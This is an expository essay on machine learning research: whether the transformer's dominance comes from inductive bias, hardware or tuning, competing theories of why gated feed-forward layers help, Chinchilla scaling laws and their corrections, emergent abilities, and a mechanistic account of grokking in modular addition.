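### Bias, hardware or tuning

The transformer may dominate because it has a better inductive bias, meaning that training tends to find better solutions from the same data and computation. Other possible reasons are that it fits parallel chips better or that engineers have spent years tuning it. These explanations are compatible, but they predict different results for the comparisons above.

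Transformers probably replaced the older recurrent networks mainly because they make better use of parallel hardware. The 2017 paper gave parallelism as one of the reasons for its design. Recurrent networks have become competitive now that their updates can run in parallel, as we would expect if sequential processing was their main problem. Slow software can also keep an architecture from being adopted, whatever its merits. Product key memory reached a lower loss than the standard transformer but trained 14 times more slowly, which Fedus and colleagues attribute at least partly to an inefficient implementation.

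But fast training isn't enough. Lightweight convolution ran 16 per cent more steps per second than the standard transformer but ended with a much higher loss. That result and the MLP-Mixer's poor scores on SuperGLUE are the best evidence here that attention has an inductive bias that suits language. In attention, the weight between two positions depends on the contents of both, so a model can match a question with the relevant sentence wherever it occurs. The weights in lightweight convolution and the MLP-Mixer don't depend on the text. The hybrids suggest that a model needs content-dependent weights in only some of its layers.

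The parallelism that makes transformers fast may also limit what they can compute in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. They added that these limits might help learning by ruling out unhelpful solutions, but had no evidence for this. Gated DeltaNet is slightly less parallel, since combining updates in pairs takes more rounds for longer texts, but it can follow the cups.

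Tuning is the hardest of the three to assess. Fedus and colleagues used settings that suited the standard transformer, and argued that a truly useful modification should work without special tuning. That is sensible for an engineer who wants an easy upgrade, but it favours the standard transformer when comparing architectures. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. The best one reduced its loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, closing about three-fifths of the gap to the standard transformer's 2.182. However, that improvement came from making the model slightly larger and cutting its repeated steps from 16 to 2, so the tuning removed much of what distinguished the design.

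Olmo Hybrid is evidence that tuning isn't the whole explanation, because it did better than Olmo 3 with a recipe its developers had built for Olmo 3. But it kept a transformer's residual connections, feed-forward layers and normalisation, so it also benefited from much of the tuning that went into those parts.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to give every architecture the same number of tuning runs and record how the best loss improves with each one. If tuning explains the transformer's lead, the gaps should shrink with more runs. They would also need to repeat the comparison on chips that balance arithmetic and memory differently. If hardware explains the lead, the ranking by training time should change from chip to chip, while the ranking by number of operations should stay the same. An advantage due to inductive bias should persist in both tests, and should be much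 larger on texts where the answer depends on matching distant passages than on texts where nearby words are enough.

This would be expensive. Testing ten architectures at five sizes, with 25 tuning runs each, would take 1,250 training runs for each type of chip, about ten times as many as Tay and colleagues did.

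## Has the success of the gated layer been explained since?

Gated layers were among the few modifications that helped when Narang, Fedus and colleagues retested transformer variants in 2021. Shazeer was a co-author of that study, so it was not an independent check, but the effect is probably real. Two papers from 2026 propose explanations for the effect, and both mention Shazeer's appeal to divine benevolence.

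An explanation devised after the result should account for the result and also for details that its author did not set out to explain. The proposed cause should operate in models like those that showed the effect, and be large enough to produce it. The best evidence would be a correct new prediction, such as one that leads to a better layer.

### The details to fit

Shazeer's full-length training runs already narrow the possibilities. The table shows how much each layer lowered the loss compared with the standard ReLU layer.

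| Layer | Gate | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Swish, GELU | None | None |
| GLU | σ, always between 0 and 1 | 0.014 |
| Bilinear | A plain linear transformation | 0.029 |
| ReGLU | ReLU | 0.032 |
| SwiGLU | Swish | 0.041 |
| GEGLU | GELU | 0.044 |

The bilinear layer, which uses multiplication alone, gives about two-thirds of the best result. The original GLU also multiplies but gives only a third. Its gate can't exceed 1, so for large inputs its output grows roughly in proportion to the input, whereas the output of the other gated layers can grow with the input's square. This suggests that the squared growth matters, but each figure comes from a single run.

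### Curved pieces instead of straight ones

Queiruga explains the advantage by the shapes of the functions each layer can compute. A ReLU unit outputs zero up to a threshold and a straight line after it, so the graph of a layer of such units is made of straight pieces. A gated ReLU unit multiplies that line by another line, which gives a parabola. For example, max(0, x − 1)(2x + 3) is zero up to x = 1 and equals 2x² + x − 3 after it. The graph of a gated layer is therefore made of curved pieces.

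To work out how much this helps, Queiruga sets the parameters by hand to approximate a smooth function of one variable. The thresholds divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal pieces, and one new unit switches on at the start of each piece. We can fit each unit to its piece from left to right without changing the fit on earlier pieces. An ordinary unit can join the two ends of the piece with a straight line. A gated unit can also match the function's second derivative, which describes how sharply it bends.

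If the function x³ is approximated with ten pieces, the largest error is 0.0071 for straight lines and 0.00038 for parabolas. With 20 pieces, the errors are 0.0018 and 0.00005. A gated unit needs five parameters here and an ordinary unit three, but the gated layer is still more accurate for the same number of parameters. With 61 parameters, an ordinary layer can produce 20 straight pieces, with a largest error of 0.0018, while a gated layer can produce 12 curved ones, with a largest error of 0.00022.

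In general, if P is the number of parameters, the error falls as P⁻² for the ordinary layer and P⁻³ for the gated one. Doubling P divides the error by four in an ordinary layer and by eight in a gated layer. To make the error a thousand times smaller, an ordinary layer needs about 32 times as many parameters and a gated layer 10 times as many.

Queiruga then trained small networks on several problems and measured how quickly the error fell as the networks got wider. The table gives the exponents, and a more negative exponent means the error fell faster.

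| Problem | Inputs | Ordinary layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + cos²πx) | 1 | −2.13 | −3.08 |
| sin(4x)sin(4y) | 2 | −0.91 | −1.55 |
| Friedman 1 (artificial) | 5 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Friedman 2 (artificial) | 4 | −0.75 | −1.12 |
| Friedman 3 (artificial) | 4 | −0.31 | −0.56 |
| Airfoil measurements | 5 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| California house prices | 8 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The one-dimensional result matches the theory closely. The gated layer also improves faster on every other problem except house prices, where there is no difference. But both exponents shrink as the number of inputs grows, roughly in inverse proportion according to Queiruga. If the pattern continued up to the 768 inputs of a feed-forward layer in Shazeer's model, doubling the parameters would reduce the error by 0.18 per cent in an ordinary layer and 0.27 per cent in a gated one. These reductions are probably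 underestimates, because the vectors inside a language model may vary in far fewer than 768 independent ways, but they show that the one-dimensional rates are a poor guide to such a model.

The theory also fits Shazeer's table badly in two places. Ungated Swish units can produce near-parabolas too, because Swish(x) + Swish(−x) equals x·tanh(x/2), which is very close to x²/2 when x is small. If curvature were what mattered, ungated Swish should have beaten ReLU. It did not, though training may have failed to find such combinations. The bilinear layer, in contrast, did better than the theory suggests. It has no thresholds, so with one input it can produce only a single parabola, however wide it is, and it would soon stop improving in Queiruga's one-dimensional test. In a transformer it did nearly as well as ReGLU, presumably because the other layers supply what it lacks.

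A steeper scaling law also implies that the gated layer's lead should persist as models grow. In Tay and colleagues' comparison of architectures, GEGLU's lead over the standard transformer was 0.12 at the smallest size, about 0.05 at the middle sizes and zero at the largest. This trend doesn't support the theory, though those models differ from Queiruga's in almost every respect and the gap may have narrowed for other reasons.

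### Faster training

Lyu and colleagues propose that gated layers train faster. Their argument depends on the condition number of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the matrix of similarities between training examples. The condition number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Each eigenvalue gives the rate at which gradient descent removes one combination of errors, so a large condition number means that training removes some combinations much more slowly than others.

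In the earlier case of two examples, each with a similarity of 2 to itself and 1 to the other, the eigenvalues are 3 for shared errors and 1 for opposite ones, so the condition number is 3. Each step multiplies an error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the eigenvalue. With η = 1/3, the first step removes the shared error, but each step leaves two-thirds of the opposite errors, which take 12 steps to fall below 1 per cent of their original size. A much larger step size wouldn't help, because the shared error would grow if η were above 2/3.

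If the similarity between the two examples is only 0.2, the eigenvalues become 2.2 and 1.8, and the condition number drops to 1.2. With η = 1/2.2, three steps bring both errors below 1 per cent.

Gating has this kind of effect on the kernel. A gated unit multiplies its usual output by p · x, where p is another list of parameters, and averaging over random values of p multiplies the similarity between two examples by the similarity of their inputs:

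K̃(x, x′) ≈ K(x, x′) × (x · x′)/d

Here K is the kernel without gating, K̃ is the kernel with it, and d is the number of entries in each input. If the entries are independent standard normal numbers, (x · x′)/d is close to 1 when an example is compared with itself. For two different examples, it is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.1 when d is 100. So gating preserves each example's similarity to itself and shrinks its similarity to the others. Training on one example then interferes less with the network's output for another.

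Lyu and colleagues state in their main theorem that, for n training examples, gating lowers the condition number from order n/d to order n/d². The estimates in their appendix are n and n/d instead. The appendix looks more reliable, because a condition number cannot be below 1, and n/d² is below 1 whenever n is smaller than d². In both versions, gating lowers the condition number by a factor of about d.

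For 10,000 examples with 100 entries each, and a hidden layer much wider than that, the appendix formulas give condition numbers of about 17,500 without gating and 280 with it. Reducing the part of the error that shrinks most slowly to 1 per cent of its starting value would take roughly 80,000 steps without gating and 1,300 with it.

The theory also implies that, at the same step size, the ordinary layer should learn faster at first because it has the larger top eigenvalue, and the gated layer should then overtake it. Lyu and colleagues observed this crossing in two-layer networks, both on random data and on handwritten digits. The crossing was less visible at larger step sizes, as the theory implies. This is good evidence that the theory describes small networks correctly.

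Lyu and colleagues have less direct evidence from larger models. Gating lowered the condition number in a vision transformer (ViT) and in GPT-2. They also compared the gap between training and test loss in gated and ungated models that had reached the same training loss. In ViT, GPT-2 and the MLP-Mixer, gating made almost no difference to the gap, and the effect was not statistically significant. Switching the optimiser from SGD to a version of Adam changed the gap much more. They conclude that gating mainly helps optimisation. This is also plausible for language models because their gap is usually small.

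### How far each theory reaches

The two theories are compatible, because a layer could both allow a better fit and help training reach it sooner. But they rest on different assumptions.

| | Queiruga | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What gating improves | The best fit a network of a given size can reach | The speed at which training approaches a fit |
| Network | One hidden ReLU layer | One very wide hidden ReLU layer |
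| Inputs | One number, unlimited examples, no noise | Independent normal entries, more examples than entries |
| Training | None in the proof | Gradient descent on squared error, with features that barely change |

A large language model has dozens of feed-forward layers with attention between them, and learns features from text by minimising a different loss. These differences matter for both theories. For instance, Queiruga acknowledges that the functions a real model has to learn may not be smooth enough for the faster rate, and that the extra curvature may stop training from finding the best fit.

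The assumption about inputs is especially important to Lyu and colleagues' explanation. If the inputs in the small example had a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.2, gating would lower the condition number only from 3 to 2.6. The vectors inside a trained transformer can be quite similar to one another, although the measurements in GPT-2 suggest that gating still helps somewhat. Adam rescales every parameter's step, so it may already correct some of the imbalance that gating reduces in plain gradient descent.

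Longer training could help distinguish the theories. If gated layers only learn faster, an ordinary layer should eventually catch up, but if they allow a better fit, some of the lead should remain. In Shazeer's experiment, GEGLU led the ReLU layer by 0.055 after 65,536 steps and by 0.044 after 524,288. Eight times as much training removed only a fifth of the lead. Both theories remain possible, because even the longer runs may have stopped well before either layer reached its best fit.

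### Gates that stop growing

Changing the gate's shape helps to show what matters about it. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, replaced SwiGLU's gate with one that rises to a peak at about 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. They trained three pairs of models at each of two sizes, with the same starting parameters and data order within each pair. Loss with the new gate was 0.11 per cent lower at 9 million parameters and 0.12 per cent higher at 30 million.

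They also removed the gate's response to large positive inputs from trained SwiGLU models. This raised the loss by 0.40 in the smaller models and 0.96 in the larger ones. Models trained with large gate values come to depend on them, although models trained without them learn to compensate. Ablating a finished model can therefore make a part look essential when training could have worked around its absence.

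Ge and colleagues used tiny models, but similar evidence comes from much larger ones. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, wanted to make training more stable. With large inputs, SwiGLU's output grows roughly as x², and these extreme values cause trouble when a chip stores numbers in only 8 bits. The *PowLU* gate grows much more slowly. At an input of 100, it is about 3.5, compared with about 100 for SwiGLU's gate.

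The new gate performed about as well as SwiGLU. In a small model, the loss was 1.912 with the new gate and 1.910 with SwiGLU. In models with 124 billion parameters, only some of which are active for each token, trained on 800 billion tokens, the new gate scored higher on 12 of 17 tests, often by small margins.

These results count against the idea, suggested by Shazeer's table, that a gate has to keep growing with its input. They are weaker evidence against Queiruga's theory, because both new gates still curve near zero, and a network could build curved pieces from that. Engineers are removing the square at large inputs, so the remaining question is why multiplying helps at ordinary ones.

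### Has theory led to a better layer?

Queiruga used the theory to design a new layer that multiplies three lines instead of two. Multiplying two lines gives parabolas, so multiplying three should give cubics, and the error should fall as P⁻⁴. In the one-dimensional test, the error fell as about P⁻³·⁵, which is faster than with the gated layer but slower than Queiruga had hoped. The paper includes no test of the new layer in a language model.

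A different theory concerns how one input can control the effect of another. In *More Expressive Feedforward Layers*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a layer that mixes several activation functions in proportions that depend on the token. They proved that a single hidden unit in this layer can compute functions such as tanh(x₁) × max(0, x₂), in which x₁ scales the effect of x₂. No ordinary layer of finite width can compute this product exactly, even with a fixed mixture of activation functions.

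Two versions of the design for gated layers beat well-tuned SwiGLU models at every size from 250 million to 2 billion parameters, usually by more than 0.01 in loss. At the largest size, the better version averaged 42.96 on four tests, compared with 42.20 for SwiGLU. In a separate check on a small model, giving SwiGLU as many extra parameters as the design adds brought almost no gain.

But the theorem predicted poorly which designs would work. The proof uses tanh to set the proportions, but in an ungated layer tanh gave a loss 0.127 higher than the standard layer's, while σ gave a loss 0.016 lower. A fixed mixture of activation functions can represent more than a single one, yet it did slightly worse in the ungated layer. Wang and colleagues point out that their theory describes what a layer can represent, not how well it trains. They found the best combination through experiments, much as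 Shazeer did.

*A Multiplicative Neural Network Architecture* (2026) offers another proposal, showing that multiplying several factors can produce a localised bump. For instance, a product of four steps, two for each coordinate, can be non-zero only inside a rectangle. Adding the steps leaves stripes that extend beyond it. In the paper's numerical experiments, the errors of a network built from products stayed near edges and boundaries, while those of an ordinary network spread more widely. A gated layer multiplies only two factors, so this is at most part of the explanation.

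The 2020 result is therefore still unexplained. Lyu and colleagues come closest, because they confirmed an unexpected consequence of their theory in small networks and found lower condition numbers in GPT-2. But they have not shown that the lower condition number reduces the loss in a language model, or that it accounts for a gain as large as 0.044. Queiruga's theory makes bolder predictions, but it conflicts with more of the evidence from transformers.

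## How much can be predicted without a theory?

Engineers can predict the loss of a large model with gated layers fairly closely without knowing why those layers help. They train a series of small models, fit a scaling law to their losses and extrapolate it to larger sizes.

### The formula and a prediction

The usual formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes:

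L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

To find the five constants, a program compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses for each run and adjusts the constants to reduce the errors. It squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. The search can settle on a poor answer, so the program repeats it from 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this approach as widely used.

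The original constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, published corrected ones:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

We can try them on two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which used about the same computation (roughly 6ND operations).

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
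| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Extra loss from limited training | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

The smaller model should therefore be slightly better. The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget between N and D. At the best division, a 1 per cent increase in N would lower the loss as much as a 1 per cent increase in D, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. For Gopher the two sides are 0.018 and 0.048, so a small percentage increase in data would have helped nearly three times as much as the same increase in parameters. For Chinchilla both are about 0.028.

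Hoffmann and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion before Chinchilla existed, and they trained Chinchilla to test it. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60.0. Although Chinchilla also used a slightly different optimiser and way of splitting text into tokens, and these two models were the only comparable pair at that scale, a risky prediction had come true.

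### Corrections

Developers had built models like Gopher partly because of an earlier law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss fell as a power of model size, data or computation, as long as neither of the other two was a bottleneck. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The balance between depth and width hardly mattered. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2.

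*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced the disagreement by reproducing the older experiment and changing one thing at a time. If the best model size grows as C^a, where C is computation, the older set-up gives an exponent a of about 0.88. (Kaplan and colleagues based their recommendation on 0.73, after adjusting for batch size.) Counting the computation in the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warmup, the period at the start when the step size gradually rises, lowered it to 0.60. The original warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the ideal training run for a very small model. Tuning the optimiser for each model size brought the exponent to 0.52.

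Hoffmann and colleagues had mainly blamed the disagreement between the two laws on how the step size shrinks later in training. But the step size didn't shrink at all in the reproduction's final runs, so shrinking it can't be essential. The laws disagreed because of ordinary experimental details, which no theory had identified as important.

The newer law needed correcting too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways, and the third, based on the formula, gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their a was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. They also found that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla, whereas the published constants implied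 about 70. One of the original authors confirmed that the mistake came from the program, which had averaged the errors instead of adding them. This made them so small that the search stopped early. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) read the chart again and also found a wider interval, more than forty times the width of the published one.

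The individual constants remain uncertain. B, for example, is estimated at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the formula to 217 of the smaller runs, each of which used at most about 1/500 of Gopher's computation. The table shows what three sets of constants imply for the same two models.

| Source of constants | E | Gopher | Chinchilla | Difference |
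|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 1.967 | 1.921 | 0.046 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 2.000 | 1.974 | 0.026 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.905 | 2.031 | 2.023 | 0.008 |

All three predict that Chinchilla does better. Their predicted losses differ by only about 5 per cent, but the size of its predicted advantage varies almost sixfold. Reading E as the true unpredictability of text would also be unwise, because its value depends so much on which runs are fitted and how.

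### Current practice

Many researchers now use a simpler method. They choose several compute budgets, train models of different sizes at each, and fit a parabola to the results to find the best size for that budget. They then fit a line through these best sizes on logarithmic scales to forecast the best size for larger budgets. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* reports systematic biases in this method. One cause is that a parabola is symmetric, while the formula's curve is lopsided whenever α and β differ.

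The method can still work well. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) applied it to an unusual kind of language model, whose units communicate in pulses. The researchers extrapolated to ten times their largest compute budget and predicted a loss of 2.74. The model they then trained reached 2.76. The error was less than 1 per cent, but 0.02 is also most of the gap in loss that the corrected constants imply between Gopher and Chinchilla. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared a rival kind of language model with ordinary ones, and recovered the familiar power laws for the ordinary models.

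The 20-to-1 ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the finished model, so developers often ignore it. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo models, for instance, were trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, or more than 800 per parameter. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) lists newer laws that account for running costs, training far beyond the 20-to-1 ratio, and data quality. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes laws for developers who have run out of new text and must repeat some of it.

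### Why a power law?

Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, which attribute the power law to the shape of the data, the structure of the task or the way networks store features.

The argument from shape starts with the fact that real data vary in far fewer ways than their raw format allows. Photographs of one face from different angles contain thousands of pixels but lie near a smooth surface, or manifold, with few dimensions. Learning then resembles mapping that surface from scattered points, and more points allow a finer resolution. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws of Deep ReLU and Deep Operator Network*, review proofs that the squared error falls with the number of examples n as

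n^(−2s/(2s + d))

where d is the number of dimensions of the surface and s measures how smooth the function is. With s = 1, halving the error takes 64 times as much data if d is 10, and about 2 million billion times as much if d is 100. So low-dimensional data could explain why learning is possible at a useful rate. But the measured β of 0.366 corresponds to about 3.5 dimensions if s is 1 and about 7 if s is 2. Unless someone measures d and s separately, almost any exponent will fit. Liu and colleagues extend the theory to networks that turn one function into another, and call their results a partial explanation.

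In another explanation, language is a large collection of separate skills, such as closing a bracket or recalling a capital city, and a network learns the most common ones first. Suppose the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A network that has learned the first n skills lacks the rarer ones, whose shares add up to roughly a constant times 1/n^α. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss follows a power law with exponent α.

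The same reasoning predicts the data exponent, β. If a network needs a minimum number of examples of each skill, it must train on about n^(1+α) tokens to learn n skills, so β should equal α/(1 + α). With α = 0.348, that gives 0.26. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated β at 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, which counts against this simple version. The original, mistaken constants fitted it better, since the predicted β was 0.25 and the published value was 0.285. Besiroglu and colleagues note that theorists had used those constants in work on the origin of scaling laws.

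The explanation from storage relies on superposition. A network can represent more features than its vectors have entries if the features' directions overlap slightly, but reading one feature then picks up a little of the others. For random directions in vectors with m entries, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the interference. A transformer's parameter count, N, is about 12 × layers × m². If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as m³ and the interference falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the measured 0.348. But Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, although the wider model should have less than half the interference. Its lack of depth may have cancelled the benefit, but then width alone can't explain the loss.

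Predicting *some* power law is an easy test for an explanation, because power laws arise in many ways. Kaplan and colleagues point out that they also occur in random forests. Simon and colleagues propose a much harder test, which is to predict the exponents from the data and the network before measuring them. They report recent progress, but no theory can yet do this reliably across realistic settings.

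The exponent that a theory must explain depends on the formula used to fit it. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for model size, far below 0.348, largely because their formula has no E. By the corrected formula, a model with a billion parameters and unlimited data has a loss of 2.17, of which only 0.36 shrinks with size. At that size, the total loss therefore falls only about as fast as N^(−0.06). The data can't fully explain the exponent, since Tay and colleagues found that different architectures improved at different rates on the same text. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) also notes that results about squared error are hard to apply to the loss that language models use.

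### Setting the step size from small models

Theory has been more useful for choosing the settings of a large training run. Training a very large model twenty times to find the best step size is too expensive, and a step size that suits a small model is usually too big for a large one.

In a layer with 1,000 inputs, each output is a sum of 1,000 products. The Adam optimiser moves every parameter by roughly the step size η, however small its gradient. If all the parameters move in a helpful direction, the output changes by about 1,000η times the typical input. With 4,000 inputs it changes four times as much, so η should be a quarter as large. The maximal-update parameterisation (μP), which came out of Greg Yang's work on infinitely wide networks, applies this kind of correction to each type of layer. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment on transformers in which the best step size fell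 with width under standard settings but stayed nearly constant with μP.

A sceptic might reply that nobody needs infinitely wide networks for this. The argument above is a toy model that fits in a paragraph, and an engineer could simply measure the best step size at several widths. Kaplan and colleagues did something similar, and fitted this rule for N parameters:

step size = 0.003239 − 0.0001395 log N

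"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gave a rule of thumb, fitted to experiments, for choosing a learning rate from a model's parameter count. The rule worked for the models studied, but the learning rate it gives falls to zero at about 12 billion parameters and is negative beyond that. The paper warned that the rule would break down above 10 billion. A power law would have stayed positive, and researchers have since fitted scaling laws to settings such as the learning rate too. So I think a sceptic is right to say that the rules could have come from experiments. Theory showed which quantity should stay constant as models grow and treated each type of layer separately, which spares engineers a lot of measurement.

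However, the theory doesn't fully explain why copying a setting from a small model works. Its guarantee applies to the limit of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues point out that real networks are far narrower, relative to their data, than the theory assumes. Copying works only if the best value stabilizes quickly as width grows, and theorists have just begun to explain why the value stabilizes so quickly.

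### From loss to abilities

Forecasting the loss means forecasting an average over all kinds of text, but a person choosing a model usually wants to know whether it can do a particular thing, such as add two long numbers.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a model's chance of getting each one right is independent and rises steadily with size. The chance of getting all ten right is the per-token chance raised to the tenth power, so it stays near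 zero until the per-token chance is high, then rises steeply.

| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 70% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 2.8% | 35% | 74% |

A test that gives credit only for perfect answers would show almost no improvement at first and then a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues used scores that gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

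This is a strong reply to the claim that something sudden happens inside the network, but it helps less with forecasting. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the sharp curve often matters more to users. To predict it, a forecaster has to know in advance which smooth quantity to track and how it will grow.

Multiple-choice tests cause a different difficulty, because a model's loss on the correct answer doesn't determine its score. If the model's probability for the correct answer rises from 30 to 35 per cent, its loss on that question falls. But if its probability for one wrong answer rises from 25 to 40 per cent at the same time, it now picks that answer.

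Better text prediction is only loosely connected to better performance on particular tasks. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, another DeepMind model, on every subset of a large test collection. It also did better on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. By one automatic measure, its unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's (0.087 on average, against 0.081). An average score over many tasks is easier to forecast than the score on a single task, but people have underestimated averages too. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

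Attempts to predict a model's scores on downstream tasks from smaller models have had mixed results. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published data in 2025 and found predictable scaling in only a minority of cases.

### Where extrapolation is unsafe

A well-fitted scaling law justifies forecasting the average loss of a somewhat larger model with the same architecture, similar data and equally careful tuning. Engineers can use the forecast to choose a model's size or to notice that a training run has gone wrong. They can also compare two designs without building both at full scale, provided they measure how each improves with size.

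Outside those conditions, the fits can fail badly. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because some had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models trained with similar amounts of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues never trained on the same text twice, so their law doesn't cover repeated data. They also found that at high compute budgets the best model size grew more slowly than a power law predicts, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

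Scaling laws can sometimes be used to predict where they will fail. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls with computation C as C^(−0.05) when the computation is allocated well, while the amount of data used, D, grows only as about C^0.26. They also found that limited data keeps the loss from falling faster than D^(−0.095), or roughly C^(−0.03). The first curve falls faster, so it eventually drops below the loss that the data allow, and one of the laws must fail. They put the crossing at about 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and training Gopher took a little over half that many.

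Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without a theory it was hard to tell when their scaling laws could be trusted. This is hard within the range of scales they studied as well as beyond it. Their most expensive mistake, the advice to spend most of a compute budget on model size, came from measurements within that range.

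## What has been found inside trained transformers?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computation inside a model, which scaling laws do not take into account. They have explained one very small transformer almost completely and parts of much larger ones. Since October 2026 they have also been debating whether large models are easier to interpret than most of these researchers had assumed.

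### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and totals wrap round, like hours on a clock, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The researchers trained the model on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

They found that the network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and picks the answer whose angle matches the sum. It does this at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, the number a becomes ka/113 turns of a circle, and whole turns make no difference. At frequency 14, the number 50 becomes 70.1° and 80 becomes 328.1°. These add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, the angle for 17.

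The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them in its attention and feed-forward layers using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Here the identity gives 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) = 0.79, the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine. The final matrices then score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the sum's angle. The right answer's angle matches the sum's, so it scores 1, but at frequency 14 the wrong answer 25 is only 3.2° away and scores almost as much. Adding the scores from all five frequencies separates the two answers.

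| Frequency | Answer 17 | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The real network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weights. With those weights fitted, the description accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this approximation, the loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the description leaves out was making the predictions slightly worse. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent.

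The account is a little less complete for individual neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward layer. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent, but that test left the other 79 unchanged.

### Why the network generalises late

The network fits its training pairs early, but its accuracy on new pairs stays low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it climbs to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". From the outside, the improvement looks sudden.

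Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could track how it developed during training. They measured the loss using only the five frequencies, which shows how well the general method works, and the training loss without those frequencies, which shows how much the network relies on memorization.

| Passes | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Loss on new pairs |
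|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network first memorises answers, then builds the general method while still holding them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the approach to other mathematical operations, describes the memorised answers as noise that hampers the general method on new pairs. The network's performance on those pairs improves suddenly once the memorised answers are gone.

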